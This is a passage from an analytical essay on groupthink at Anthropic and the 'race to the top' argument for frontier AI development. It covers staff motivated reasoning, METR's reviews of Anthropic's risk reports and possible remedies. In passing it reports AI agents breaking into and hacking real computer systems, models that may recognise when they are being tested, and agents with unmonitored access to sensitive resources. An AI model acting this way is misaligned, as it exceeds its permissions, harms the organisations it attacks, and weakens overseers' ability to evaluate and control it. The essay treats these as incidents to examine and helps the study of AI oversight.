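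The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that several companies and governments are trying to build AI more capable than people, and one careful company can't stop them by staying out. If it takes part, it can study the most capable models for dangers and show that safety measures are affordable, and legislators listen to it because it knows the technology. If it withdrew, its researchers and customers would go to its rivals. This only works if the company is at or near the front, so it has to keep up even when it would rather slow down.

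Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", and some evidence supports it. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on what safeguards its models would need at each level of capability, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. In an October 2026 reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei also credited Anthropic with a key role in California's frontier AI law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange.

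Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety at Anthropic, has argued that a competitive company can work out cheap precautions and get the rest of the industry to adopt them. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a personal interest in the question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more pessimistic when he joined to help design Claude's character, which suggests that a person can take a job at Anthropic without believing the company is safe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought no company had an adequate plan. He still expected to do more good inside Anthropic than outside it.

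Whether the argument works depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 12 per cent if a careful one does. By competing, the careful company gets a 40 per cent chance of leading, but it also speeds everyone up, which adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins. Competing then changes the overall risk by

0.4 × (20 − 12) − 2 = 1.2

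points in the right direction. If the rival's risk is really 16 per cent, the first term falls to 1.6 and competing makes the world 0.4 points more dangerous. An error of four points about a competitor is enough to turn a noble job into a harmful one.

### How believers could explain away the evidence

Shaya Zarkesh led an infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned in the summer of 2026. In the open letter *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that staff justify pushing ahead by distrusting competitors, so the more charitably they view OpenAI, the less comfortable they can be with their own work. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that the work might have done harm, and recognized the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. This resembles Bénabou's account, except that Anthropic's employees are protecting their view of themselves as well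 as their hopes.

Someone determined to keep believing in the argument could fit almost any event into it.

| What happens | How a believer could take it |
|---|---|
| A rival's model causes harm | Rivals are careless, so the company must stay ahead |
| The company's own model causes harm | The danger is real, so careful people must be in charge of it |
| A rival becomes more careful | The race to the top is working, so the company should continue |
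| The company falls behind | It is losing influence and must speed up |
| The company takes the lead | It has influence at last and must not lose it |
| The company breaks a promise | It had to, because rivals made no such promise |

Each of these replies might be correct, but they all recommend the same course, and critics say that Anthropic has followed it. Zarkesh recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. On this account, each step made sense as a way of keeping up, and together they took the company to a position its founders had once wanted to avoid.

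Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he argues that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, on the grounds that others would build it less safely, must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make this necessary. He does not claim to know whether building it on those grounds is moral. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to whom Jacob Coxon had been criticising when Coxon resigned.

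Amodei's reply to Calvin is the fullest defence. Calvin had listed nine complaints, among them $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the end of Anthropic's promise to stop unilaterally if it could not show its models were safe, and a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering out biological weapons requests so aggressively that it lost business. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including the comment about second place. He defended the other six as ordinary business or necessary flexibility, and wrote that much of what Calvin criticised followed from Anthropic's basic strategy.

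Amodei conceded points about how the company had carried out or explained its strategy, but he used the strategy itself to answer complaints related to racing. A leader whose strategy was right would do the same, so the pattern doesn't prove groupthink. But an employee who wanted to know whether the strategy was right would learn little from how well Amodei can use it to defend individual decisions.

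She could learn more by testing its assumptions one at a time. Do rivals adopt Anthropic's precautions, and would they have done so anyway? How soon do rivals match each new Anthropic model, and do they spend more after its release? Has the company ever accepted falling behind for the sake of safety? The six-week training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November counts in the company's favour on the last question, and Zarkesh gives it a great deal of credit for that. Critics have also asked employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, which makes that evidence harder to explain away when it arrives.

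### The same test for OpenAI

OpenAI used a similar argument before Anthropic existed. According to the journalist Karen Hao, leaders at OpenAI reasoned in 2019 that because large language models could be dangerous, the company should build them as fast as possible to gain a lead, but delay releasing them. Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for this. Hao also reports that in Anthropic's meetings he regularly said "unlike Sam" or "unlike OpenAI" during his updates. Staff at several companies now think that AI is safer in their own company's hands than in a competitor's. Most of them must be wrong, and each group has the same reasons for confidence.

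In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain how their models had broken into real computer systems, and each first gave a more comfortable explanation than the one that emerged later. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who oppose both companies, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI's AI agents began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. They write that OpenAI only partially admitted this at the end of July, and that an outside investigation in August showed it to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and its researchers judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

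OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which AI companies normally guard closely. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of OpenAI as a reckless rival. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same, but adds that a slowdown based on perplexity might suit OpenAI commercially. Anthropic's staff can use this case to examine how they judge others. If they would call the same disclosure brave coming from Anthropic but tactical coming from OpenAI, the difference comes from their own attitudes.

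### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can sometimes see problems that a united staff misses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. The first was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-authored. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. In May 2026, METR judged that a section of a later report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

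In October METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

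A like-minded group tends to miss this sort of criticism. Everyone agreed with the conclusion, so people inside the company had little reason to ask whether the arguments supported it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, and did neither. However, the review was light and based only on the company's internal report.

METR had much more access for two assessments that it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic did use its right to remove material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,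 explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it also means that competition gives Anthropic a reason to withhold the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether it is competing safely.

Amodei promised in September to give evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also argues that METR's evaluators wouldn't count as independent under the rules for accountants, because of two connections that METR itself disclosed: some evaluators have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those employees.

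METR's published criticisms suggest that friendship has not silenced it. But people who move in the same circles may also share assumptions, which is a subtler problem. METR is well placed to notice that Anthropic's monitoring is weak, but someone from another background might be quicker to question whether a safety-minded company should be building such models at all.

### Weighing openness against closure

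Anthropic is unusually open about its faults. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the limitations of its own case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses embarrassing episodes from the report, such as a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and AI agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Amodei told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. A group showing groupthink as Janis described it would be unlikely to publish such a report or welcome such criticism.

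The signs of resistance to criticism at Anthropic mostly concern the belief that the company should exist. People there readily admit that AI is dangerous, which if anything strengthens the case for the company, and that their own safeguards have failed, which doesn't threaten it. Admitting that competitors are about as careful, or that Anthropic has sped up the race more than it has made it safer, would threaten that case directly. Zarkesh, a former employee, writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, but that this possibility became harder to dismiss as competitors came to share many of Anthropic's concerns. One person's account can't show how common that discomfort is, and people who resign have their own reasons to think they were right to go.

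Friendly critics are also becoming scarcer. Nolan reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Staff can dismiss opponents who never wished them well more easily than critics who share their values and used to defend them.

OpenAI may be less prone to this kind of groupthink because its staff seem to agree on less. But if Coxon was right that they have not taken in what is at stake, fewer of them would raise an alarm, and the company could still miss bad news.

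### Remedies

The traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice. But in experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a colleague with a sincere objection came up with more original ideas than those who faced a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more reasons for their original view, perhaps because they felt they had now heard the other side.

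An AI company would do better to employ people who really disagree. On the question of racing, the most useful dissenter at Anthropic might be someone who thinks well of OpenAI. Anthropic employs many former OpenAI employees, but most of them chose to leave, so they are probably less charitable towards OpenAI than the colleagues who stayed.

Preparing for outside review can lead a company to find faults in its own work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three break-ins. While gathering files to share with METR, its staff noticed a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

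However, reviewers need definite claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because these companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test, but nobody yet knows how to confirm that a model that passed it would never try to escape human control.

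Protections for people who report problems have to be in place before bad news arrives. In Bénabou's model, the members of a group already in denial may all want to silence someone who brings bad news, because hearing it would only make them miserable. Beforehand, the same people would have agreed to protect that person, because denial makes them worse off on average. In the numerical example, it leaves each of them about 0.37 worse off. Some of that loss comes when the news is good, because people who are used to fooling themselves can't fully enjoy it. People also have less reason to start ignoring bad news if they know someone will bring it back to their attention.

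None of this helps with employees who doubt the strategy and assume they are alone. A company could survey staff anonymously, asking how likely they think it is that the world would be safer without the company, and how they think their colleagues would answer. A large gap between the two answers would suggest the kind of norm that Li and Van den Steen describe. Leaders would have to share the results with everyone, because doubters who never see them will keep voicing agreement in meetings.
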